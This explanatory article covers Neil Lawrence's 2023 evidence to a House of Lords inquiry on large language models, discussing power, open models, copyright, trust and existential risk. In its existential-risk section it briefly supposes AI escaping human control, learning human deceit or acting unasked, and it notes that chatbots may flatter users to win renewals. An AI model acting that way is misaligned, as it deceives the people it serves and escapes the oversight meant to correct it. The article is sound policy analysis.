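# Neil Lawrence's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

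## What was the inquiry, and who spoke at its first hearing?

Neil Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. On 12 September 2023, he gave evidence alongside three other witnesses to a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. It was the committee's first public hearing on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The hearings continued until 28 November, and the committee published its report on 2 February 2024.

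### The committee and its remit

A select committee is a group of members whom one House of Parliament appoints to examine a policy area and report on it. It usually invites written submissions and then questions a smaller number of people in public, whose spoken answers are called oral evidence. The Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. When it reported, it had 13 members and was chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston. Nine of them attended the first hearing. The official transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), uses one number for each line of questioning, including follow-ups. The committee cites answers by these numbers, so "Q3" means the third line of questioning in the inquiry.

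The committee makes recommendations to ministers, who reply in writing and may reject any of them. The inquiry's web page, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models*, lists the government's response to the 2024 report and letters between the chair and the department, which continued until October 2024.

The inquiry opened in July 2023 with a call for written evidence. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023) reprinted the questions. The committee asked how LLMs would develop over the next three years, what the greatest risks and opportunities were, and what would follow if open-source models proliferated. It also asked whether UK regulators had the expertise and money to cope. At the hearing, Stowell said she wanted to focus on the present, which left little room for longer-term questions.

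The chair had already set out some of her own concerns in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*. She said the committee needed to be clear about who would wield power as the models spread, and warned against letting the most frightening predictions distract from pressing concerns. Lawrence's evidence raises both themes, but she held these concerns independently of him, and any claim about his influence has to allow for that.

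Much of the inquiry concerned the government's AI White Paper of March 2023, a policy document that proposed no new AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles in their own sectors:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles had no statutory force. "Central functions", staffed by officials, would coordinate the regulators. Copyright, computing power and skills fell outside the paper's scope, though the committee took evidence on all three.

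The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) reports that members heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence over the course of the inquiry. Lawrence sent in no written evidence, so everything he told the inquiry is in his answers that afternoon. The chair had asked for "big picture" answers at this first session, and she cut the last line of questioning short because a minister had risen to speak in the chamber.

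### LLMs, open and closed

An LLM is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Developers collect the text, often with bots that copy it from websites. They then "pre-train" the model by adjusting its parameters (or weights), the internal numbers that determine its output. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can fit the model to a narrower task. The committee explained that the design favours what is probable and plausible over what is factually correct. This is partly why LLMs produce "hallucinations", answers that sound right but are wrong.

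Stowell asked Lawrence to define the technology, and he offered his own name for it, "human analogue machine". He meant "analogue" in the old engineering sense. His example was the MONIAC, a machine in the Science Museum that models the UK economy with water, so that an operator can change a tax rate and watch the tanks fill. In his account, an LLM is a similar analogue of human thought because developers build it from human data.

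An open model has trained parameters that other people can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own systems and sets the terms on which others can use it. Some models fall between the two, since a company may publish the parameters but withhold the training data. The committee used the term "open access" because people disagree about what counts as "open source".

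### The other three witnesses

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, had spent eleven weeks as unpaid chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up that year to evaluate the most advanced models. He told the committee that he reported to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that he had recruited ten researchers so far. He had been an active investor in some AI companies, and said he had reviewed every investment with the department's most senior official and agreed to sell holdings, at some cost to himself.

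His appointment touched on regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern, which was a concern throughout the inquiry. The committee said this could happen through lobbying, or if officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts. Hiring someone like Hogarth gives the state expertise of its own, but it also brings in a person with money in the industry. The committee reported no suggestion of a link between his investments and government policy, though it wanted more openness about such cases.

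Jean Innes had become chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, that July. Lord Lipsey, a committee member, put it to her that people were increasingly criticising the institute's sense of direction, and she rejected the criticism. The committee's specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, was also a research director at the institute and had agreed to limits on his work for it. CSaP's *Professor Neil Lawrence*, a Cambridge profile page, lists Lawrence as a Senior AI Fellow of the institute.

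Ben Brooks ran public policy at Stability AI, a UK-based company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its business rested on open models. Brooks said his colleagues had fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, within days of its release, and that users had downloaded their version about 300,000 times in a month. When he urged the government to fund open development, he was also arguing for his employer's commercial interests. Hogarth said more generally at Q10 that companies that release open models have business reasons for doing so.

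No company that mainly sold access to closed models was on the panel on 12 September, so the large developers of those models did not respond to criticism that day. Google DeepMind and Microsoft gave oral evidence later in the autumn, and OpenAI submitted written evidence.

### Lawrence's career and interests

Lawrence introduced himself as a professor at Cambridge but said he was "speaking independently" rather than for the university. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, he completed his doctorate there in 2000, held posts at Microsoft Research and the University of Manchester, and became a professor at Sheffield. He then spent three years as Director of Machine Learning at Amazon's Cambridge office. At the hearing he drew on his time at Amazon, where he had worked on bringing machine learning into the company's supply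 chain.

A gift from DeepMind, Google's London AI company, funded Lawrence's chair. The University of Cambridge said when it announced the post that the holder would have "full academic freedom" in research. The gift is still a relevant interest, because Google DeepMind builds closed models and gave evidence to the same inquiry. Any influence on his evidence is hard to see, since he told the committee that big technology companies wanted closed ecosystems because they did not want competitors to disrupt them.

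There may also be a link on the other side of that argument. OpenUK, which promotes open technology, names Lawrence as chair and Brooks as a member on its *AI Advisory Board* page. The page is undated, so it does not establish that either man held his position in September 2023.

Lawrence had also advised the government through two bodies. One was the AI Council, an expert group that dated from 2019. The government's membership page, *AI Council*, lists him and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind among the members, who sat as individuals and not for their employers, according to the page. The other was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that wrote guidance and standards for the responsible use of data and AI. He joined the board in 2021 and later became its interim chair, according to the centre's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023).

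Lawrence was still on the ethics board when it closed on 9 September 2023. Minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) show that he chaired its last meeting on 5 September, a week before he appeared in the Lords. The evidence for his place on the AI Council is a little weaker. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020), a register of interests last updated in November 2022, lists him as a current member of the council, which closed the following July. He very probably stayed until then, but the register doesn't cover the last eight months.

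At the hearing, Lawrence said he had worked with government for seven years "under the employment of DSIT", the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to a correction in a footnote to the transcript, the department had existed only since February 2023, his appointment to the ethics board had come through an earlier department, and his work on the AI Council was unpaid. Those two posts cover about four of the seven years.

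According to the same minutes, staff told the ethics board on 5 September that the centre was leading work on the government's response to the inquiry. Lawrence chaired the centre's advisers until his term ended, three days before he testified. Nobody mentioned this overlap at the hearing.

### A change of direction in 2023

The two bodies closed during a rapid reorganisation. The dates below, except for the hearing date, come from a timeline in the committee's report.

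| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the broad class of AI that includes LLMs |
| 24 April | It gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 7 June | The Prime Minister announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The department names Hogarth as the taskforce's leader |
| 7 July | The department announces that it has disbanded the AI Council |
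| 7 September | The Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 9 September | The ethics centre's advisory board closes |
| 12 September | Lawrence and Hogarth appear before the Lords committee |
| 1–2 November | The government hosts the AI Safety Summit and turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute |

The taskforce's stated purpose changed along with its name. In April the government wanted it to build British capability and encourage the adoption of safe models. By September its emphasis was on evaluating risk in the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. In November the new institute kept the safety research, while the work on public-sector use and national capability stayed in the department. The committee saw these changes as a move from balancing innovation with risk towards a primary focus on safety.

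When Lawrence's board called the word "safety" ambiguous, staff replied that for the taskforce and the summit it referred to long-term frontier risks. The committee later divided the gravest risks into catastrophic and existential. It used a scale from the government's National Risk Register to define a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 1,000 UK deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. An existential risk is a global threat to human life. In the basic existential scenario, people build highly capable AI into military, political or economic systems and then lose control of it. Hogarth said the taskforce's immediate work concerned cyberattacks and biological attacks, which could be catastrophic without being existential.

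A former adviser had fairly clear reasons to see a change of direction. Both closed bodies had broad remits that included the economic and social benefits of AI. The taskforce's new advisory board drew its members mainly from AI research and national security, and Baroness Harding pointed out at the hearing that it had no ethicist. Hogarth replied that more appointments were coming and that the board already included a practising GP. At their last meeting, the ethics advisers had told a minister, Sir John Whittingdale, that the framing of the summit might prove divisive, and had asked how the centre's work would survive competing priorities. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had sat on the AI Council with Lawrence, later told the committee that the government had "pivoted" towards safety and security.

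The government disputed this account. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the two bodies had closed because the department needed to be more agile, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. Some of the older work continued, including a £400,000 competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems. In a written answer reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), Camrose added that the ethics board's fixed terms had ended in September. But an anonymous former member told Computer Weekly, in *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, that the department could have kept the board going.

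Lawrence said little in public about the closure. In his farewell statement he praised the centre's staff and made no complaint. He told Recorded Future News, which broke the story, that he had had "strong suspicions" about the disbanding but that nobody had discussed it with him before the decision. It is unclear from Computer Weekly's account of the remark whether he doubted the official reasons or had only seen the closure coming.

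## What did Lawrence say about who controls the technology?

Most of what Lawrence told the committee about LLMs concerned power: who builds the models, who gets to use them, and how their owners make money. He set out his main points in reply to Q3, in which Lord Hall of Birkenhead, a committee member, asked the witnesses to separate hype from reality over the next three years. Lawrence said this was difficult to answer at such a time of change, then discussed the invention of writing.

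### Scribes and the car-parts maker

In the transcript published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Lawrence starts from the point that writing transformed societies by letting people store ideas and share them over time. He thinks Europeans were lucky because the script they received from the Phoenicians was already fairly simple, so literacy could spread quickly when printing arrived.

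Lawrence thought software engineers were still the scribes of computing. He said they control the machines, as a modern guild, and so have "an incredible amount of power over Governments". When Hall asked who the scribes were, Lawrence described a 3D-printed copy of a clay tablet he had brought. It recorded corn yields in the ancient city of Nippur, and he called it "a little Excel spreadsheet". He said accountants invented writing and poets used it later, and he thought computing had reached the same transition. He didn't explain why, but presumably it is because people can give an LLM instructions in ordinary language, without an engineer.

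Lawrence gave the NHS and a car-parts manufacturer in Rotherham, an industrial town near Sheffield, as examples of who might gain. In the good outcome, organisations like these can use the technology for their own purposes. In the bad outcome, they can't use it but hostile groups can, and his example of such a group was the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that spread false information around a US election.

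The comparison has a gap because scribes were a profession, while Lawrence's later remarks are about companies, and engineers do not own the models they build. An LLM could weaken the engineers' profession while strengthening the companies. Jean Innes pointed out in the same round of answers that LLMs can write code, which would ease a shortage of programmers. If that happens, the Rotherham firm may need fewer programmers but still depend on whoever owns the model.

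Lawrence called these "wicked problems", a policy term for problems too tangled for any simple solution. He said the market would deal with them if they were easy to solve and profitable, so the responsibility falls to government. He identified two main things for government to steer.

### Open or closed, advertising or subscription

Lawrence treated the choice between open and closed models as a question about who builds and controls them. He pointed to the early internet, when open-source software (programs whose code anyone can use and alter) enabled Google to compete with Microsoft. A newcomer could build on free components instead of buying them from the company it hoped to challenge. He said the big technology companies now dominate and want closed ecosystems so that nobody can challenge them the same way. He saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

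Lawrence did not say how the capture would happen. One way would be for large companies to press for safety rules that they can afford to follow but small developers of open models cannot. But he accepted that the security case against openness was serious. He compared it to an argument in the early days of the internet over whether the public should have strong security tools. Opponents cited defence, and supporters replied that nobody could do business online without secure communications. He said Parliament was still dealing with the consequences in 2023 through the Online Safety Bill.

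The Google example supports only part of his case, because open software helped Google enter a market but didn't stop it from coming to dominate search. At Q8, Ben Brooks of Stability AI described the result as 20 years of a digital economy with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers.

Lawrence said the business model also needed steering. He pointed to the previous wave of machine learning, the systems that choose what people see online. Each model was simple and often easy to explain, but together they had effects on society, such as echo chambers, that nobody could necessarily predict from the individual models. He partly blamed advertising. A company that sells adverts asks how to get people to engage with its platform, not what they want from it. He thought this was harmless on a small scale but damaging on a very large one. A company funded by subscriptions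 has more reason to give people a service they want, including over the longer term.

Lawrence named two of the four combinations, "subscription but open, subscription but closed", and left the rest to the committee. He said he had no clear answers on either choice. His reasoning suggests something like this:

| | Advertisers pay | Subscribers pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Open model** | The company profits from attention, but users who dislike the adverts can find another host for the same model. | The company sells hosting or support, and has to compete with anyone else who runs the model. |
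| **Closed model** | One company controls the model and profits from holding people's attention. This is the closest to social media. | One company controls the model but has to satisfy the people who pay. Those who can't pay may go without. |

A closed model paid for by advertising is clearly the worst case for Lawrence. It is harder to say what he should think of a closed model sold by subscription. Subscriptions improve the company's incentives, but he wanted Rotherham to have access, and subscribers have to pay for a service that adverts could make free. Subscriptions also don't remove the incentive to hook people, since a chatbot that flatters its users may get more renewals. That incentive is probably weaker than under advertising, because with a flat fee each extra hour of use adds to the company's computing bill without bringing in more money.

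Open models alone don't solve the Rotherham problem either, because someone, usually a software engineer, has to install, adapt and maintain them. Brooks answered that independent developers would use open models to build cheap, specialised tools for other people. They may well do so, but a closed chatbot that works in plain English could reach the factory sooner, with the chatbot's owner setting the terms.

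### Reading, copying and access to culture

Access came up again at Q4, when Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked about copyright. Lawrence said that copyright arrived with the printing press and distinguishes reading from copying, so he may read anything but not copy it. He said that with LLMs this distinction was "absolutely in tatters".

This goes too far as a statement of law. Developers make copies of works when they collect training data, so a court can still ask whether the copying was lawful, and Innes noted that US courts already had such cases. Lawrence is more convincing about why the distinction used to work. The law could leave reading unregulated because a human reader takes in a limited number of books and rarely turns them into a rival product. A developer can process a large part of everything ever written and sell the result. Brooks described training as a kind of reading.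 He said the model learns how to read and write and does not store the text, and he believed that the US doctrine of fair use protected this.

If Brooks is right, authors have no say over what may be the most valuable use of their work. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes to remedy this with "learnright", a new exclusive right to license AI training, because AI systems process information far faster and more cheaply than people do. Adopting this right would in effect mean accepting Lawrence's diagnosis and requiring permission for some machine reading.

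But Lawrence was at least as worried about the public's access to the models. He cited a paper by his colleague Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, without giving its title. It was probably *Data Rivers*, whose abstract discusses the same issue. She writes that intellectual-property "fences" threaten tools such as GPT-4, but that restricted public access is arguably the greater threat. Lawrence recalled her giving a talk in the Natural History Museum, which is free to enter, while children looked at the exhibits. If a model is a distilled version of human culture, he asked, what does it mean to restrict access to it, and for its owner to give nothing back?

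These two complaints conflict. Paying creators for training data raises the cost of building a model, which the largest companies can best afford. Free use of the data helps small developers but gives creators nothing. Lawrence's preferred solution was data intermediaries, organisations that manage data on behalf of the people it comes from. He said he had been "a driver" of that work, but feared that the national data strategy had stalled. Delacroix was still arguing for something broader than copyright in 2026. Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026) wrote in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* that UK and EU policy discussions concentrated on two mechanisms: exceptions that let developers mine text and data unless rightsholders opt out, and duties to disclose training data.

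### Hogarth and Brooks on openness

At Q10 Baroness Featherstone asked whether power would lie with big technology companies or with open-source AI, and said she found the companies' motives terrifying. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, answered first and agreed with much of what Lawrence had said earlier. He said closed systems are opaque. Lawrence had told the committee that LLMs contained the whole of the internet, but Hogarth pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what it had used to train GPT-4. He also thought closed models could have a "rich get richer" effect, in which the best model attracts users, and their money pays for the next one. He doubted that a government would want to put sensitive data about taxpayers into a private company's system.

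He then objected to treating openness as a public good in itself. Companies release open models as a business strategy. Google developed Android to catch up with Apple, and a company can give away one layer of technology to undercut a rival that charges for it. This is a problem for Lawrence's claim that big companies want closed ecosystems, since Meta released Llama openly. A company's preference seems to depend on where it makes its money as well as on its size. It could also decide not to release future models openly.

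Hogarth's more serious objection was that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, however people use it, whereas a closed model can more or less be switched off. He pointed out that malicious users had fine-tuned open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. He also worried that openness speeds up the whole field when safety work is already behind.

Brooks replied that the choice was "not either/or". He said closed models would keep pushing the limits of the technology, while open ones would help ordinary organisations adopt it. He accepted that open supply chains make it less clear who is responsible, because one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds the product. He proposed safeguards at every stage, from training the model to detecting harmful output online. These make misuse harder, but they don't let anyone shut down a model after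 its release. Hogarth's point still holds for any model dangerous enough that a single bad release would matter.

### "Autocracy by the back door"

Lawrence spoke last at Q10. He said that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wanted the US to back large technology companies as the only way forward. Lawrence was concerned that with large tech in control "we effectively have autocracy by the back door". He said that even if Schmidt was right, a country that wanted to keep its democracy would have to look for innovative solutions. Nobody responded to these comments, and Lord Kamall, a committee member, then asked about data and copyright.

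The remark takes up one sentence, and it needs several premises to hold:

1. A few companies keep control of the most useful models, and no open model is a good enough substitute.
2. Citizens and public bodies come to rely on those models for things they can't easily do without.
3. The companies use that reliance to set terms for everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.
4. Voters, courts and regulators can't force them to stop.

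Lawrence had argued for parts of this. In his account, scribes have power over governments, and he had warned of regulatory capture. Some of the point about reliance comes from Brooks, who expected language models to become critical infrastructure. Jack Corrigan, who wrote a report on AI competition for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also connects market concentration with democracy. In The Capitol Forum's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition with Jack Corrigan*, he predicts that if governments don't intervene, the industry will keep consolidating around Big Tech and become less innovative and less resilient. He wanted his report to address democratic governance, among other concerns.

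Lawrence's claim that nobody could stop the companies is the weakest part of his argument. He gave no reason for it, and Hogarth had just made the opposing point that closed systems give a government more control in some ways. Concentration makes the companies more powerful, but five companies are easier to regulate than everyone who has downloaded a model. Several dominant companies that compete with each other are also an oligopoly, which is bad but leaves their customers some choice. "Autocracy" fits only if the state has lost the ability or the will to act, which is why much of the argument depends on capture.

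Lawrence said "the observatory" was very important. A footnote to the transcript explains that he meant the coordination layer proposed in the White Paper.

### Was he fair to Schmidt?

Lawrence referred to "Eric Schmidt's report on security", almost certainly the March 2021 *Final Report* of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. If so, Lawrence summarized it poorly. In the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states will have the resources" for the biggest breakthroughs. They asked for $40 billion to "expand and democratize" federal research, and called it a modest down payment.

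In *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), Schmidt, Work and colleagues asked Congress to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. They also wanted a national research infrastructure with shared cloud computing and open training data. In NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the commissioners proposed a new federal agency to fund universities and non-profits as well as companies, partly because professors and graduate students were leaving for industry. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners saw consolidation in the AI industry as a threat to American competitiveness.

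Lawrence's suspicion still has some merit. Schmidt and Work also wanted the government to partner with US companies, and the commissioners included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Google and Microsoft members abstained on two chapters, including the one on innovation, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Spending meant to widen access might also have ended up with the same companies. For example, the AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* argues that the only plausible way to build the national AI research resource, a later plan, soon was to license computing from the large technology companies.

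Schmidt's later statements, which Lawrence also mentioned, fit Lawrence's description better. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported a television interview from that May in which Schmidt said that nobody outside the industry could set reasonable boundaries for AI, and that he would prefer an agreement among "the key players" to premature regulation. That would leave large companies in control of the rules, but it is different from saying that the state must back them. *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, states the view Lawrence described more clearly. It argues that the US government cannot match China's subsidies, so it must strengthen its large technology companies to avoid losing.

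### The three years to September 2026

The period the committee asked about has now ended. So far, the evidence is against the premise that a few companies would keep the useful models to themselves. In September 2023 Brooks told the committee that the best open language model, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, rivalled GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had already released GPT-4. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, has since described a narrowing gap, although American laboratories still release the most capable models.

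The developers of the leading open models have changed too. Brooks's examples were Abu Dhabi, Meta and his own company, and no witness mentioned a Chinese one. According to the Atlantic Council, Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of use at the end of 2024 to 30% over the course of 2025. These figures come from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to reach many companies' models. They are better evidence about developers than about AI use in general, because they leave out the many people who go straight to ChatGPT or Gemini. Downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, show a similar shift, and Chinese models overtook American ones there during 2025.

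This complicates Lawrence's argument. A manufacturer in Rotherham can now avoid depending on a large American company, but often by running a model from a country that is itself an autocracy. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, which limits its power over the user, but it still decided what went into the training. Chinese developers have gained ground by giving models away, which also complicates the case for backing large companies. CNAS (2026), a report from a US security think tank, recommends restricting Chinese firms' access to the American market where the risks justify it, but also acknowledges the demand for open models and the drawbacks of leaving the market for them to China.

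Some parts of the wider market are more concentrated than others. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, points to vigorous competition among model developers and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that showed how much a company could do with less expensive hardware. CSET warned that the market was beginning to solidify and that delay would entrench the incumbents. The Open Markets Institute (OMI), a campaign group, argues that promising start-ups are being absorbed, as happened in search and social media. These claims are compatible, because there can be plenty of good models while a few companies hold most of the talent and the computing power that even open models need.

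Lawrence's worry about advertising now looks well placed. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for American users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, while more expensive plans would stay free of adverts. It promised that adverts would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in the product, which is the incentive Lawrence had described. He had presented advertising and subscription as alternative futures for the industry, but one company can offer both, with the incentives he distrusted applying to the users who pay least.

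British regulators have used their powers, though mostly in older markets. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows it to impose rules on Google's conduct. The decision covered the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results but not its chatbot, Gemini.

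## Did Lawrence reject the existential-risk view of AI?

Lawrence did not reject the existential-risk view in his evidence to the Lords, because he never discussed it. Nobody at the hearing on 12 September 2023 used the phrase "existential risk", and no member asked whether AI might threaten humanity. Ian Hogarth came closest when he said that $20 billion had gone into companies trying to build superintelligent AI, up from $20 million a decade earlier.

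Lawrence was more direct outside Parliament. That June he had warned a minister about "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He later called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, "kind of nonsense". He is known as a sceptic because of remarks like these. Some of his evidence to the committee is also relevant to the question, especially a remark about "universal intelligence".

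### Could any intelligence dominate?

According to the transcript from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Lawrence said in his answer at Q2 about what an LLM is that he disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it recalled a time when people hoped to solve every problem from first principles, through logic. Machine learning is empirical, meaning that a system learns from data and inherits the mistakes in it. Because logic-based programs and LLMs both run on digital computers, people expect an LLM to be logical and always correct.

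Lawrence said researchers had tried for years to make computers converse by analysing grammar. This proved impossible "because there is no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate". LLMs became able to converse by compressing an enormous amount of human writing instead, which is why he called them human analogue machines.

Lawrence was explaining why logic had failed at language, not addressing whether machines could take over. Even as an account of that failure, his explanation is odd, because the failure shows that logic was the wrong method for language, but a better method might still do well at everything.

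He explained the idea more fully in Koetsier's podcast interview *AGI*, recorded after his book *The Atomic Human* came out in 2024. There he asked what an "artificial general vehicle" would look like. It might be a bicycle, a pick-up truck or a spy plane, depending on what someone wants to do with it. No vehicle can have every good quality, because one that carries more is heavier and therefore slower. He thinks intelligence has similar trade-offs. Some people plan and others improvise, and which approach works better depends on how uncertain the task turns out to be.

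Lawrence accepted that intelligence has some general principles, much as many vehicles use wheels. He objected to the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale and that machines are moving up it. He traced this idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman and to Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, though those origins don't show that it is false.

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem is a similar formal result in machine learning. No learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. But only some of those problems arise in practice, and one method can be much better than another at the ones people care about.

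Even if Lawrence is right that universal intelligence is impossible, dangerous AI systems are still possible. A system could do great harm if it were good enough at a few things, such as finding security flaws or persuading people. By his own account, humans aren't universally intelligent, yet we have driven many other species to extinction. His vehicle analogy has the same problem. There is no general vehicle, but he described the spy plane as faster than any missile the Soviet Union had, and a country with trucks, ships and aircraft will usually defeat one with bicycles. A developer could likewise combine specialised systems, or run thousands of copies of one.

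Harm on a smaller scale requires even less intelligence. Jeffries, writing in *The Spectator*, applied Lawrence's term to the self-driving system that killed a pedestrian, Herzberg. The system, which was not generally intelligent, had processed her bicycle as travelling along the road when she was walking across it.

The claim weakens one argument for existential risk, that intelligence is a single quantity and machines will eventually have enough of it to do anything. If abilities trade off against each other, a model that gets much better at mathematics may be no better at running a war. This gives us reason to expect uneven progress, and perhaps some warning, but it doesn't show that we are safe.

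The phrase "human analogue machine" is also not especially reassuring, because a machine that learns from human data can presumably learn human methods of deceit along with human mistakes. Lawrence also told the committee that a computer has many millions of times a person's bandwidth, the rate at which it can take in and pass on information. He put the figure at 300 million in the Koetsier interview. A human analogue with that much more bandwidth could behave very differently from a person.

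### Trust and a dead brother's jacket

Lawrence spent more of his evidence on trust. At Q3 Lord Hall asked whether hallucinations were fixable or inherent in LLMs. Lawrence said this was not yet settled, then discussed how people decide what to believe. He thought the internet was changing from a land of information with lakes of misinformation into a sea of misinformation with islands of information. He cited Wikipedia as a source people can mostly rely on, because it has dedicated editors and processes around them. He doubted that people would watermark AI-generated text, since the label would make it less valuable. He thought they were more likely to vouch for what they published, including text written with a computer's help.

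Lawrence took the principle from Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and member of the Lords whose 2002 BBC Reith lectures were titled *A Question of Trust*. He said she argued that process cannot replace trust. He called her lectures the most important on AI he had ever heard, though they were not about AI.

Then he told the committee that he was wearing his dead brother's jacket because he wanted his brother with him that day, and that an LLM could never say this to them. An LLM can produce the sentence, but it has no brother and loses nothing if the sentence is false, whereas Lawrence could damage his reputation by misleading a committee. He concluded that AI should support people in making decisions and not replace them in consequential ones. Orbit's *Skin in the game*, the page for a later podcast interview, attributes a similar view to him, that accountability requires having something at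 stake, so machines cannot be accountable for a decision as people must be.

Other witnesses agreed with much of this. A week later Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells LLMs, told the committee that nobody should rely on them for safety-critical decisions, though using them to choose shoes was fine. Ben Brooks had more faith in certification. He pointed out at Q4 that society certifies doctors and lawyers without expecting them never to be wrong, and he thought regulators could eventually hold AI to a minimum standard in the same way, though the tests for this were still very underdeveloped. In medicine, a regulator licenses doctors, but they still answer for their patients.

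Lawrence's rule would reduce existential risk if people kept to it, because a person would stay in charge of important decisions even where AI had a role in military or political systems. But checking takes time and money, and an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day is barely deciding anything. The rule also doesn't cover a system that does something nobody asked it to do.

### The quarrel over the taskforce

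Lawrence's criticism of the Frontier AI Taskforce was mostly about how governments learn to use technology, rather than doubt about the risks it studied. He began at Q6 by supporting the approach, and said he had pushed for projects with sponsors at the top of government. He said that after a colleague at another company won over the chief financial officer, the officer started approving money for machine learning across the business.

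Lawrence worried about "absorptive capacity", a management term for how well an organisation takes in ideas from outside. One way to build it is to put specialists in the teams responsible for a problem, as he said Amazon did. The alternative is a central group, which brings in deep expertise quickly but struggles to spread it. He had chaired a group that collected ideas for the taskforce on the department's behalf. Some of those ideas involved working with government call centres, where staff could show the experts what the problems were.

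Lawrence appears to have thought the security risks were real. He called security "a really live issue", but wondered why the work wasn't in the Ministry of Defence. The United States had put its own task force under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. He also wanted Britain to work with Canada and the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, because the Americans could ignore Britain or Canada alone.

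At Q8 Lawrence said he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about the lack of expertise in government, given his own years of advising it. He compared the taskforce's funding, which he described as £100 million over five years, with the roughly £7 billion a year that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has to spend. The committee's 2024 report gives the taskforce's funding period as two years. At Q9 he gave a figure for quantum research, which he believed was getting more money than AI.

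| Programme | Total | Per year | Compared with £7 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, over five years | £100 million | £20 million | 0.3% |
| Taskforce, over two years | £100 million | £50 million | 0.7% |
| Quantum research, over ten years | £900 million | £90 million | 1.3% |

The taskforce's share is tiny by either calculation. But UKRI's budget pays for all the sciences, and ministers can't simply redirect it, because under the Haldane principle researchers decide which projects deserve funding. Lawrence acknowledged the principle and asked how far Britain followed it. He made a better comparison with two existing £30 million programmes, a hub for trustworthy autonomous systems and a programme for responsible AI. Together they equalled 60% of the taskforce's funding, and he was "utterly confused" that such investments got so little attention while the government was announcing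 a safety summit.

Hogarth had given most of his answer at Q5, before Lawrence raised any of this. Baroness Harding had asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than create opportunities. Hogarth said it was there for both, and called the order of work "a sequencing challenge". He had learned from start-ups that a team that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing. He also said that people at the leading companies were warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that acting late could do great harm. He cited WannaCry, the ransomware attack that cost the NHS about £90 million and disrupted more than 80 trusts.

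He also had a partial answer on defence. The head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser both sat on his advisory board. He said that when he arrived, the department had one machine-learning researcher, so the government was depending on companies to assess themselves.

Hogarth's argument is more convincing on testing models. Finding out whether a model could help with a cyberattack requires a few people who know such models very well, and a central team is a sensible way to hire them. Lawrence's case for spreading expertise is stronger for public services. Hogarth expected the taskforce to work on AI's opportunities eventually, but when it became the AI Safety Institute that November, the work on public-sector use stayed in the department.

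### What he said outside Parliament

Lawrence's clearest dated statement on existential risk is a letter he wrote to Chloe Smith, the Science Secretary, on 6 June 2023, the day before the Prime Minister announced the summit (Lawrence, 2023). He accepted that any new technology brings dangers, but the direction of the public debate worried him. He wanted ministers to concentrate on practical measures already under way, including the Online Safety Bill, a bill on competition in digital markets, and a standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. He supported the AI White Paper and its plan to watch for new problems.

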